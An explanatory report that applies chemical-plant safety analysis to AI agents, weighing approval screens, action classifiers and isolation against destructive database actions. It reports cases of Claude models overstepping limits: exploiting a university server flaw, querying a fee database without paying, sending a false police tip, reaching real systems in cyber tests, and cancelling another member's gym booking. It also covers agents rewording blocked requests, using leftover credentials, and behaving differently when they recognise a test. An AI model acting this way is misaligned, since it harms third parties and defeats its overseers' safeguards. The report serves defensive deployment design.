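People may pay more attention when a company asks them to approve a few large decisions rather than many small ones. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3 per cent of its requests for individual actions, although many of those rejections are probably about preferences rather than safety. The employee in the example has to approve about 96 changes every working day and sees a destructive one about every five months.

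### How often classifiers miss them

Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the commands in the same study, and its performance did not decline in longer sessions. In other tests, the miss rate depended heavily on the type of action.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes testing a classifier on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. The classifier missed 17 per cent of them, though with so few actions the true rate could be from about 8 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

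*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher miss rates. The researchers gave three coding agents 128 routine tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and compared each proposed action with a list of what the agent was allowed to change. The table shows how often each product's own checker was wrong.

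| Product | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |

Codex and Qwen Code blocked permitted actions slightly more often than forbidden ones, though the difference could be due to chance.

The main reason was that nobody had told the checkers the rules. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, and it proposed deleting a colleague's. The benchmark allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the user had not said so. This makes the test a little unfair to the checkers, but people often leave such rules out of real requests.

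When Yang and colleagues added the rule to the request, the checkers missed only 8 to 26 per cent of the same actions and blocked no more than 3 per cent of the permitted ones. Using a stronger model without the rule did not help Codex or Qwen Code. With Claude Code, misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict and the product treats a refusal as a block. In another set of tasks, the stronger model also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions, up from 23.

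A missing rule can therefore cause several safeguards to fail together. A second classifier would probably miss the same actions, and so would an employee who did not know the rule. Writing the rule down takes little effort and may also make the agent attempt fewer forbidden actions. In 384 further runs with the rules stated, no agent proposed a forbidden action. However, showing with 95 per cent confidence that an agent does so at most once in 10,000 tasks would take about 30,000 tasks without an attempt.

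Classifiers that look for prompt injection are harder to assess. Claude Code scans the material its agent reads and adds a warning if something looks like an injected instruction. Anthropic commissioned tests from the company Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 attacks ten times each against three Claude models with this scan and the action classifier switched on. None succeeded. With the equivalent protection in Codex, 5.83 per cent of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But even without these classifiers, the average success rate against recent Claude models was only 0.09 per cent, so the tests are weak evidence of how much the classifiers contributed. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and an attacker who adapted them to a current model might do better.

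Attacks designed to get past the action classifier itself were more successful. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12 per cent of them. After Anthropic improved the classifier, it missed 7 per cent.

Outside testers have also found gaps in the monitoring that AI companies use on their own agents (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*).

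### Whether approval and classifiers fail together

Anthropic's study of testers is unusually useful because Anthropic tried both safeguards on the same commands. The published totals are enough to calculate the full results.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

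If the testers and the classifier had failed independently, about 910 × 116 ÷ 1,053 = 100 commands would have got past both. In fact, 110 did. The testers caught only 5 per cent of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked, and this difference is unlikely to be chance. Adding a person to the classifier reduced the number of missed commands from 116 to 110.

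With these results, the company in the example would suffer 2.4 × 110 ÷ 1,053 = 0.25 losses a year, costing about $1.25 million. Assuming independence would have given $1.14 million, which is close enough for this kind of analysis. The error is small because the testers caught so little. It is much larger when an analyst believes that reviewers are good, as in the original example, where assuming independence reduced the estimate from $1.2 million to $240,000.

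Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, recommend using several safeguards at once, arguing that an attacker who defeats one still faces the others. Their formal result about combining safeguards assumes that each monitor observes different events, but in practice an approval screen and a classifier often examine the same command.

A deployer can make safeguards more independent by giving them different information. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It also doesn't receive tool outputs, which protects it from any text injected there but prevents it from checking whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. In the example, the database could count the rows a command would delete and show that number to the employee,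 who would no longer have to rely on the agent's description.

The order of the safeguards matters too. To save time, the company might ask the employee to review only the changes that the classifier blocks. The employee could then correct false alarms but would never see the harmful changes that the classifier missed, and might approve some that it had rightly blocked. A single setting can also switch off both safeguards. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. The table applies these possibilities to the example.

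| Arrangement | Destructive attempts that succeed | Losses a year | Average yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 100% | 2.4 | $12 million |
| Both must allow the change, and they fail independently | 10% × 20% = 2% | 0.048 | $240,000 |
| Both must allow it, but the employee misses all the classifier's misses | 10% | 0.24 | $1.2 million |
| Independent, but both are off for a quarter of tasks | 25% + (75% × 2%) = 26.5% | 0.636 | $3.18 million |
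| The employee reviews only what the classifier blocks | 10% + (90% × 20%) = 28% | 0.672 | $3.36 million |

The same two safeguards can therefore cost the company $240,000 or over $3 million a year, depending on how it arranges them. The company can measure how well they work together by planting harmless imitations of destructive commands and counting how many get past both. It would need many of these, because the classifier would miss only about 20 out of 200. If the employee caught 16 of those 20, the employee's true catch rate for commands the classifier misses could still be anywhere from about 56 to 94 per cent.

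### Redesigning the database job

Suppose the company instead gives the agent a copy of the database and no login for the live one. A destructive attempt now costs $20,000, mostly in staff time to restore the copy and repeat the lost work. With no approval and no classifier, the yearly cost is 2.4 × $20,000 = $48,000, a fifth of the original design's cost even if that design's safeguards are independent.

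The agent's work is useful only if it reaches the live database, so the company also needs a release step. A separate program compares the copy with the original and applies the changes that pass its checks. This step adds a new source of harm because the checks can miss bad changes. Suppose 1 per cent of the bad changes get through and each costs $500,000. That loss is smaller than before because the release program can edit records but can't delete tables or backups.

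| Part of the redesign | Calculation | Average yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the copy | 2.4 × $20,000 | $48,000 |
| Bad changes that reach the live database | 2.4 × 1% × $500,000 | $12,000 |
| Total | | $60,000 |

The redesign also makes the company less dependent on knowing how likely the safeguards are to fail together. The cost of the original design is five times higher if they fail together than if they fail independently. In the redesign, $48,000 of the $60,000 does not depend on any safeguard working, provided the agent can't reach the live database another way, such as with a leftover credential. The calculation leaves out the risk of theft from the copy.

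### What would reverse the result

The table shows how far each input could rise before the redesign cost as much as the original, with the other inputs unchanged.

| Input | Value in the example | Break-even if the original safeguards are independent | Break-even if approval adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad changes that get through the release step | 1% | 16% | 96% |
| Cost of each bad change that gets through | $500,000 | $8 million | $48 million |
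| Cost of each destructive attempt on the copy | $20,000 | $95,000 | $495,000 |
| Extra yearly cost of running the redesign | $0 | $180,000 | $1.14 million |

The release step's miss rate is the input most likely to reverse the result. If an employee just clicks "approve", the step could easily miss more than 16 per cent of bad changes. At the rate in Anthropic's study, where people missed 86 per cent, the redesign would cost about $1.1 million a year, far more than the $240,000 originally estimated. But a fair comparison would assume equally careless reviewers in both designs. The original would then cost $1.25 million, so the redesign would still be slightly cheaper.

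The release step should therefore include checks that don't depend on anyone's attention. For example, the program could refuse any release that deletes more than 100 records, and run the company's tests on the result. Ng and colleagues call this kind of check hard evidence, because it doesn't require trusting the agent's account of its own work. An employee could then review one list of changes a day instead of 96 separate requests.

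The table leaves out how often the agent attempts something destructive. This rate changes both designs' expected losses by the same proportion, so it can't change which design has the lower losses. But it matters once the redesign has running costs. If a better model made only one destructive attempt in 100,000 tasks, the redesign would save between $18,000 and $114,000 a year, depending on whether the original safeguards are independent. If maintaining the copy and the release program cost $150,000 a year, the company would do better on average to keep the original design, although it would still face a possible $5 million loss.

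### Using removal and safeguards together

The redesign still has safeguards, but they don't need to reduce the risk as much. Amyotte told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that the standard diagram of layer of protection analysis puts inherently safer design at the centre, with the other layers around it. In the formula, a safer design reduces the frequency of the initiating event or the size of the loss, and the safeguards reduce the share of events that lead to a loss.

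People who build software for running agents already tend to combine isolation with other controls. In Hu's survey of 70 agent projects, 31 per cent ran the agent's code in containers, which isolate it from the rest of the computer. All of the projects that used containers also had a policy engine, software that checks actions against written rules, compared with 23 per cent of the other projects. These developers did not treat isolation as a reason to leave out other controls. The survey does not show that using containers leads developers to add policy engines, since projects with more money or more cautious customers may simply do both.

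Du and colleagues recommend a similar combination for the Advanced Photon Source. As well as narrow tools and fixed limits, they want a searchable record of every tool call and its result, an operator who can override the agent immediately, and a mode in which the operator must confirm any action that can't be undone. Limiting confirmation to those actions would also give the operator fewer requests to read. They add that an approval the agent remembers does not count as authorisation.

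### The record an assessor should ask for

Someone who assesses a deployment, such as an auditor or a customer, needs to know both the design and how the deployer chose it. Bayer, for example, left no sign that it had compared alternatives to its storage limit at Institute. A record of how the deployer chose the database agent's design could fit on one page.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
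| Loss considered | Destruction of live customer data, costing $5 million |
| Options considered | Approval and a classifier on the live database; a fixed script; a copy with a release step |
| Reasons for rejection | Approval and the classifier examine the same command and may fail together; the script could do only 60 per cent of the tasks |
| Assumptions and their sources | One destructive attempt in 10,000 tasks, from one attempt in the first 10,000 logged; 1 per cent of bad changes pass the release step, from 3 misses in 300 planted faults |
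| What would change the decision | The release step misses more than 16 per cent, or running costs exceed $180,000 a year |
| What must not change without a review | The agent has no login for the live database |

The assessor should check where each number came from. Chambers and Pearson describe an engineer who knew only that the company had always used the same error rates. They prefer site records to manufacturers' figures, which may come from ideal conditions. Anthropic's miss rates are likewise manufacturer's figures, so a deployer should replace them with its own results when it can.

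In this record, the first assumption is the weakest. A single attempt in 10,000 tasks is consistent with a true rate more than five times as high, which would raise the expected cost of the redesign from $60,000 to over $300,000 a year. The assessor should also ask whether the log counts every attempt or only those that succeeded. If it counts only successes and a classifier was already running, multiplying the figure by the classifier's miss rate would count the classifier's benefit twice.

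The deployer can't answer these questions without good logs. Hu found that 40 per cent of the agent projects kept no record of security events and only 5 per cent kept one designed to reveal tampering. A company that wants to measure its own miss rates should check what security records the software keeps before choosing it.

The reasons for a safety feature also belong in the record. Amyotte repeats Hendershot's warning that people who later modify a plant may remove an inherently safer feature because nobody wrote down what it was for. An engineer who finds the release step slow may well ask to give the agent a login for the live database, and whoever handles that request may not know that the missing login prevents the $5 million loss.

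## Where agents that adapt differ from chemicals

The redesigned database job costs only $60,000 a year because the agent has no login for the live database. The most serious objection to borrowing a method from chemical engineering is that the agent may look for another way in, whereas chlorine that a waterworks has stopped storing can't return to the tank by itself.

### Working around a restriction

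Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) sorts actions that Claude models took on real websites into four groups. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms when it should not have, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for loading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

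Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives examples from the report. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, so it exploited a flaw to run commands on the university's server. Claude Mythos 5, working on a researcher's statistics project, queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

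The case that drew most attention began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model submitted an anonymous tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found the tip marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to them. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police in the second week of October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

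Anthropic had told Haiku never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, so Haiku didn't have to get around a restriction to send the false tip. The company believes the model was only producing example content, which is plausible. If so, the cause was a missing rule, as it was for most of the forbidden actions that permission checkers approved in Yang and colleagues' tests. A browser that couldn't submit forms would have prevented the tip without anyone having to think of the rule.

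Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour (Europa Press, *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA*, 2026). It also moved some public evaluations offline, stopped running others, and began changing how it trains its models. In process safety terms, it removed a hazard because it did not yet trust an active safeguard, and it plans to bring the hazard back once it does. Anthropic has built tools that blocked every case in the report when it tested them, but this is a fairly weak test because it already knew what those cases looked like.

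Anthropic thinks the cases had minimal real-world impact and knows of none that involved customer data. They also seem to be rare. In *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne summarises the model card for Mythos Preview and reports that the model got around restrictions in under 0.01 per cent of its responses. But at that rate, a company whose agents produce two million responses a month could still see up to 200 such cases in that time.

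The behaviour also occurs outside AI companies. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* describes a test in which the security firm Aikido recreated an incident involving an Australian software developer. An agent had to book a class at a simulated gym that limited how far ahead members could book. The agent got around the limit in nine of ten runs, and in two of them it also cancelled another member's reservation. Ten runs are too few for a precise rate, and Aikido had built the weakness into the simulation. However, the task was an ordinary errand, and the gym's server could have prevented both actions by checking each request itself.

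### When the barrier is real

An agent that tries another route does no harm if no other route exists. Several incidents in cybersecurity tests help show whether removing access works against an agent that looks for ways around it.

Anthropic disclosed three of these incidents on 30 July 2026, in which Claude models had gained access to real companies' systems during exercises that were supposed to be simulations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident from the same partner's tests. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of runs that it thought might have had internet access, but missed a set that also had it. Staff noticed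 the missing set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

In all four incidents, someone had told the model that it had no internet access, and everyone involved apparently believed it. The inventory therefore omitted internet access that the environment actually had.

Anthropic also looked for escapes from its own sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it runs agents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that in recent internal evaluations of unreleased models, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through a sandbox to reach outside resources. It did find models taking advantage of sandboxes that staff had set up wrongly, although this didn't compromise any outside systems. The evidence comes from automated monitoring, which can miss things,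 but it suggests that setup mistakes were a bigger problem than models breaking out of properly built sandboxes.

Telling a model about a boundary offers much less protection. AISI, the British government's testing institute, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for an exercise that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer enables internet access by default.

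These tests exaggerate the danger of an office agent, because the model is told to attack something and runs without safeguards that released models have. Anthropic adds that in the four earlier incidents the models kept to the exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid evidence or coordinated with other agents. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. A deployer should not rely on an agent to notice a missing barrier and behave as if it were there.

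Chemicals can get past barriers too. Liquid under pressure escapes through the weakest joint, and the sulphur in hot oil corroded through the pipe at Richmond. An engineer can predict much of this from the temperature, the pressure and the metal. The ways an agent can get past a barrier also depend on what it can work out, which is harder to measure.

Agents that adapt are more like plant operators than chemicals. A larger heater at Institute would have removed the operators' reason for bypassing the interlock. A deployer can similarly reduce an agent's reason to bypass safeguards by giving it an approved way to finish its job or report that it can't. For example, an agent that can send its changes to a release program has less reason to look for a login.

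### An inventory that grows

A tank's volume is fixed, so an engineer can know the most it will hold, but an agent's hazard inventory can grow while the agent works, without anyone deciding to add to it.

PocketOS's agent gained the ability to delete a live database when it found a token in a file. An agent's abilities can also grow when its tools change. If a company adds a refund function to an order system, an agent with broad access to that system may be able to issue refunds even if nobody has edited its permissions. An agent with memory can keep a password that a colleague pasted into a conversation.

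An agent that can start copies of itself can also increase its rate of action, the first term in the maximum credible loss. With a hundred copies instead of ten, the refund agent could make 300 payments a minute. The product 300 × 20 × $500 is $3 million, more than the $2 million in its account, so only the account balance would limit the loss.

Hazards accumulate in chemical plants too, as methomyl did at the plant in Institute, West Virginia. But the size of the vessel limited how much methomyl could collect, whereas a single credential can give an agent access to all of a company's systems. The closest equivalent to a vessel wall for agents is a limit that the agent can't change, such as a cap on copies that the hosting service enforces or a temporary computer that the company deletes after each job.

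### The same permissions with a new model

When a company upgrades the model behind an agent, the upgrade may change what the agent can do with its permissions, even though the list of permissions stays the same.

Upgrading the model often helps. According to the same summary by hugobowne, Mythos Preview had a destructive behaviour rate of 18 to 25 per cent in one set of coding tests, compared with 40 to 48 per cent for Opus 4.6. These rates are high because the testers wrote the start of the model's response for it, so the rates are useful for comparing models but not for predicting accidents. But Mythos Preview was also the model that got into the university's server, which takes skill as well as persistence, and a less capable model might have tried and failed.

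A better-behaved model can therefore be more dangerous if it can use routes that the old one couldn't. Suppose an upgrade halves the database agent's destructive attempts from 2.4 to 1.2 a year, but raises the share that reach the live database through a forgotten credential from 1 in 50 to 1 in 10. Live deletions then rise from 0.048 to 0.12 a year. If there is no credential to find, the upgrade halves the losses.

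Changing the model can also make behaviour worse. In Gray Swan's tests, one Google model cheated nearly eight times as often as another. Sometimes the deployer does not choose the change, because the provider updates the model without changing its name. Similarly, at the Richmond refinery, the oil changed while the pipe carrying it stayed the same.

### No data sheet

Suppliers of hazardous chemicals provide a safety data sheet, which lists properties such as the temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapour to ignite. The nearest equivalent for a model is its system card, in which the developer describes how it tested the model and what it found. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* rates the model as "substantially more aligned than its predecessor". That rating may well be accurate even though this model sent the false tip.

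A flammable liquid ignites at the same temperature whether or not anyone is measuring it, but an AI agent may behave differently if it recognises a test, which makes testing harder. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic says Haiku 4.5 often remarked during one group of tests that it was being tested. The company did not trust the results to represent real situations, so it left out the full results.

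Chemical data sheets also have gaps, but the information that could have prevented most of the reactive accidents in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's study was already public. By contrast, nobody could have looked up what Haiku 4.5 would write in a police form.

This is a reason to base decisions on access where possible, because a deployer can check what a credential permits without predicting what the model will do. But a list of credentials is not enough, as the university's server shows. A skilled model may be able to get into any badly protected system it can connect to, so the inventory should include every system the agent can reach over the network.

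### Attackers and identical copies

Layer of protection analysis usually assumes that accidents and safeguard failures coincide only by chance, but an attacker can make them coincide. If the company in the database example switches off its safeguards for some tasks, an attacker who can tell when they are off and waits until then will succeed almost every time.

People attack chemical plants too. Union Carbide has long maintained that a worker deliberately let water into the tank at Bhopal, which many others dispute. Under either explanation, less gas would have escaped if the tank had held less methyl isocyanate. Removing a hazard also protects against attackers who adapt, because even a well-timed attack can't use an agent to steal data it can't reach. A rate such as one attempt in 10,000 tasks is much less useful against an attacker, because it describes the agent's own mistakes and an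 attacker can try as often as they like.

Running copies of one model makes an attacker's work easier. An email that tricks one copy of the refund agent into paying out can probably trick all ten, so the loss may be ten times as large before staff can stop the agents. Similarly, a faulty batch of identical valves can weaken several lines in a plant at once. But valves wear at different speeds, so the first failure often gives some warning, while an attacker can send the same email to every copy within a second.

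Using two different models would reduce the chance that all ten copies fail together, but it would also give the attacker two models to try. A lower limit on total refunds is simpler and works against both joint failures and attacks. Different models are more valuable when one checks the other's work, because a classifier built on the same model as the agent may make the same mistake in judging an action.

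### How adaptation changes the calculation

Suppose the company in the database example moves its agent to a copy but overlooks an old credential for the live database in a settings file. If 1 destructive attempt in 50 reaches the live database through that credential, the yearly cost is:

2.4 × 1/50 × $5 million = $240,000 for live deletions

2.4 × 49/50 × $25,000 = $58,800 for the other attempts

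The $25,000 is the average cost of an attempt on the copy, including the small chance that a bad change gets through the release step. The total is about $299,000, more than the $240,000 that approval and a classifier would cost on the live database if the two failed independently. One forgotten credential has made the redesign almost five times as expensive as the company thought. The break-even point is about 1 attempt in 66.

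This comparison favors the original design because it assumes that the original agent never uses the credential. An agent with its own login has less need to look for another, but it has a reason to look if an employee or a classifier has just blocked it. If the original agent also used the credential in 1 attempt in 50, and the safeguards checked only its ordinary login, the original design would cost $475,000 a year.

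A persistent agent can also reword a request until someone allows it, and so get past safeguards without finding a new route. The table assumes that each try has the same chance of success, which is probably too pessimistic for minor changes in wording.

| Behaviour | Approval and classifier on the live database | Copy with a release step |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | $240,000 | $60,000 |
| 1 attempt in 50 uses the old credential, only in the redesign | $240,000 | $299,000 |
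| 1 attempt in 50 uses it in either design | $475,000 | $299,000 |
| No old credential, but the agent tries each blocked change up to three times | $706,000 | $84,000 |

On these figures, adaptation strengthens the case for removal if the removal is complete, but can reverse it if the removal is incomplete. Retrying nearly triples the cost of the original design but adds only $24,000 to that of the redesign, because an agent can't get a missing login by rewording its request. The forgotten credential adds about $239,000 to the cost of the redesign, so the company could spend a good deal looking for it and still save money.

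The company can look for routes to the live database by reading configuration files. It could also ask a security tester, or a capable agent in a supervised session, to try to reach a dummy version of the live database from the agent's machine by any means available. If the attempt fails, a route may still exist, but a skilled search is better evidence than an empty list of permissions. Replacing the live database's credentials is often easier than searching, since it makes every forgotten copy of the old ones useless, though it may also break a program that nobody knew was using them.

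The company can then add an active safeguard, an alarm for any connection from the agent's machine to the live database. This alarm would be useless in the original design because the agent connects all day. The redesign removes any legitimate reason to connect, so the alarm is more reliable and deserves attention every time it goes off.

### Analysing the agent as a decision-maker

Layer of protection analysis is a poor fit for the false police tip because no part of the system broke. The browser and the form worked, and the model did something its instructions had not forbidden.

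System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards of this kind. It comes from STAMP, an accident model that treats safety as a matter of control. In this model, accidents happen when no person or device keeps a system within its safe limits. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, argue that older methods work best when a system behaves predictably, doesn't learn, and fails because a part breaks. Mylius (2025) and Ayvali (2025) also applied STPA to AI systems.

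For the database agent, the four steps of the method might look like this.

1. Name the losses and the conditions that could lead to them. The loss is the destruction of customer data, and the dangerous condition is that the agent can send commands to the live database while treating it as the copy.
2. Draw who controls what, and what information comes back. Staff control the agent through instructions and permissions and see its logs. The agent controls the database through its tools and sees the results of its queries.
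3. List the actions that would be unsafe, and when. Deleting a table is unsafe if the table is live, and cancelling a credential is unsafe if it happens too late.
4. Work out how each could come about. The agent might rely on a misleading name, or staff might read the logs only once a week.

The agent appears twice in the second step, since it controls the database and staff control it. Barrett and colleagues consider this dual role important. Their prompts for the fourth step cover the controller's decisions, its picture of what it controls, the process itself, and the sensors, actuators and delays in between. In the case of the police tip, the prompts about sensors and delays would have led someone to ask how Anthropic would learn that a model had submitted a form, and how soon. Anthropic learned of the submission 72 days after it happened.

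Barrett and colleagues' framework covers a single simple arrangement and leaves out teams of agents, self-modifying systems, and shared control between people and AI. They demonstrate it on an intelligence agency that uses agents to monitor chats, which shows that an analyst can apply it but not that it prevents more accidents than other methods. STPA also gives no frequencies, so it can't show whether the copy or the approval step is cheaper. A deployer could use STPA to look for routes such as the forgotten credential, then use layer of protection analysis to decide which ones matter most.

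A quicker approach is to treat the agent as a human operator, as Du and colleagues do when they call the agents at an X-ray laboratory fallible operators. This lets designers draw on decades of experience with people who skip steps, misread displays and work around obstacles to finish the job. But error rates from studies of people don't transfer to agents. An agent doesn't get tired at the end of a 12-hour shift, but it may mistake a sentence in a supplier's invoice for an order from the plant manager, which no operator would do. A second operator may also catch what the first missed, because people differ from one another, but a second copy of the same model is less likely to.

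### Management of change for an agent

The temporary pipe at Flixborough is a standard example of why plants need management of change, a safety review before any alteration. American rules exempt a replacement in kind, such as a new valve that meets the old one's specification. A new model is not a replacement in kind, even if it has the same name and price. The table lists events that should require a review of an agent.

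| Event | What to check |
|---|---|
| A new model, or a provider's update to the current one | Repeat the tests with planted faults; ask whether known weaknesses have become usable |
| A new tool or extension, or a new function in a connected system | Combine the abilities of all the tools again, as in step three |
| A new or broader credential | Everything it permits, and any credentials it leads to |
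| Memory that lasts between sessions | Whether outsiders' text can get into it |
| More copies, or permission to start them | The maximum credible loss at the new rate |
| A move to another computer or network | What the agent can connect to from there |
| A new duty, or new instructions | Whether the old limits still suit the job |
| A safeguard that someone switches off or loosens | Who will restore it, and when |
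| An incident involving the same model elsewhere | Whether the same thing could happen here |

If every small change needed a full review, people would soon start avoiding reviews. A team that makes 40 changes a year and spends two days on each review would use 80 working days. A shorter first check can establish whether the change gives the agent a new ability, connects it to a new system or raises its maximum credible loss. If it does none of these, the person making the change can record that and carry on. A model update should always get at least the planted-fault tests, because it can change the agent's behaviour without doing any of these things.

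Deployers should pin the model version where the provider allows it, so that the model changes only when they choose to update it. They should also set temporary access to expire automatically, because an engineer who lends an agent a live credential to fix an urgent fault may forget to revoke it.

Reviews catch only the changes that people know about, so deployers also need to watch for access that the agent has gained without anyone granting it. The clearest sign is that the agent does something it should not be able to do, such as reporting figures from a database it has no login for. People may be pleased with the result and not ask how the agent got it. Other signs include accounts, keys or scheduled jobs that the agent has created, and connections to systems outside the inventory. A sudden rise in the bill for running the model may mean that more copies are running than anyone intended.

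A fall in the number of blocked requests is harder to interpret, because the agent may have improved or may have found a route that nobody is checking. The deployer can compare the number of blocked requests with the work completed. If an agent used to need help with ten jobs a week and now finishes all of them without asking, someone should check how it finished the last few.
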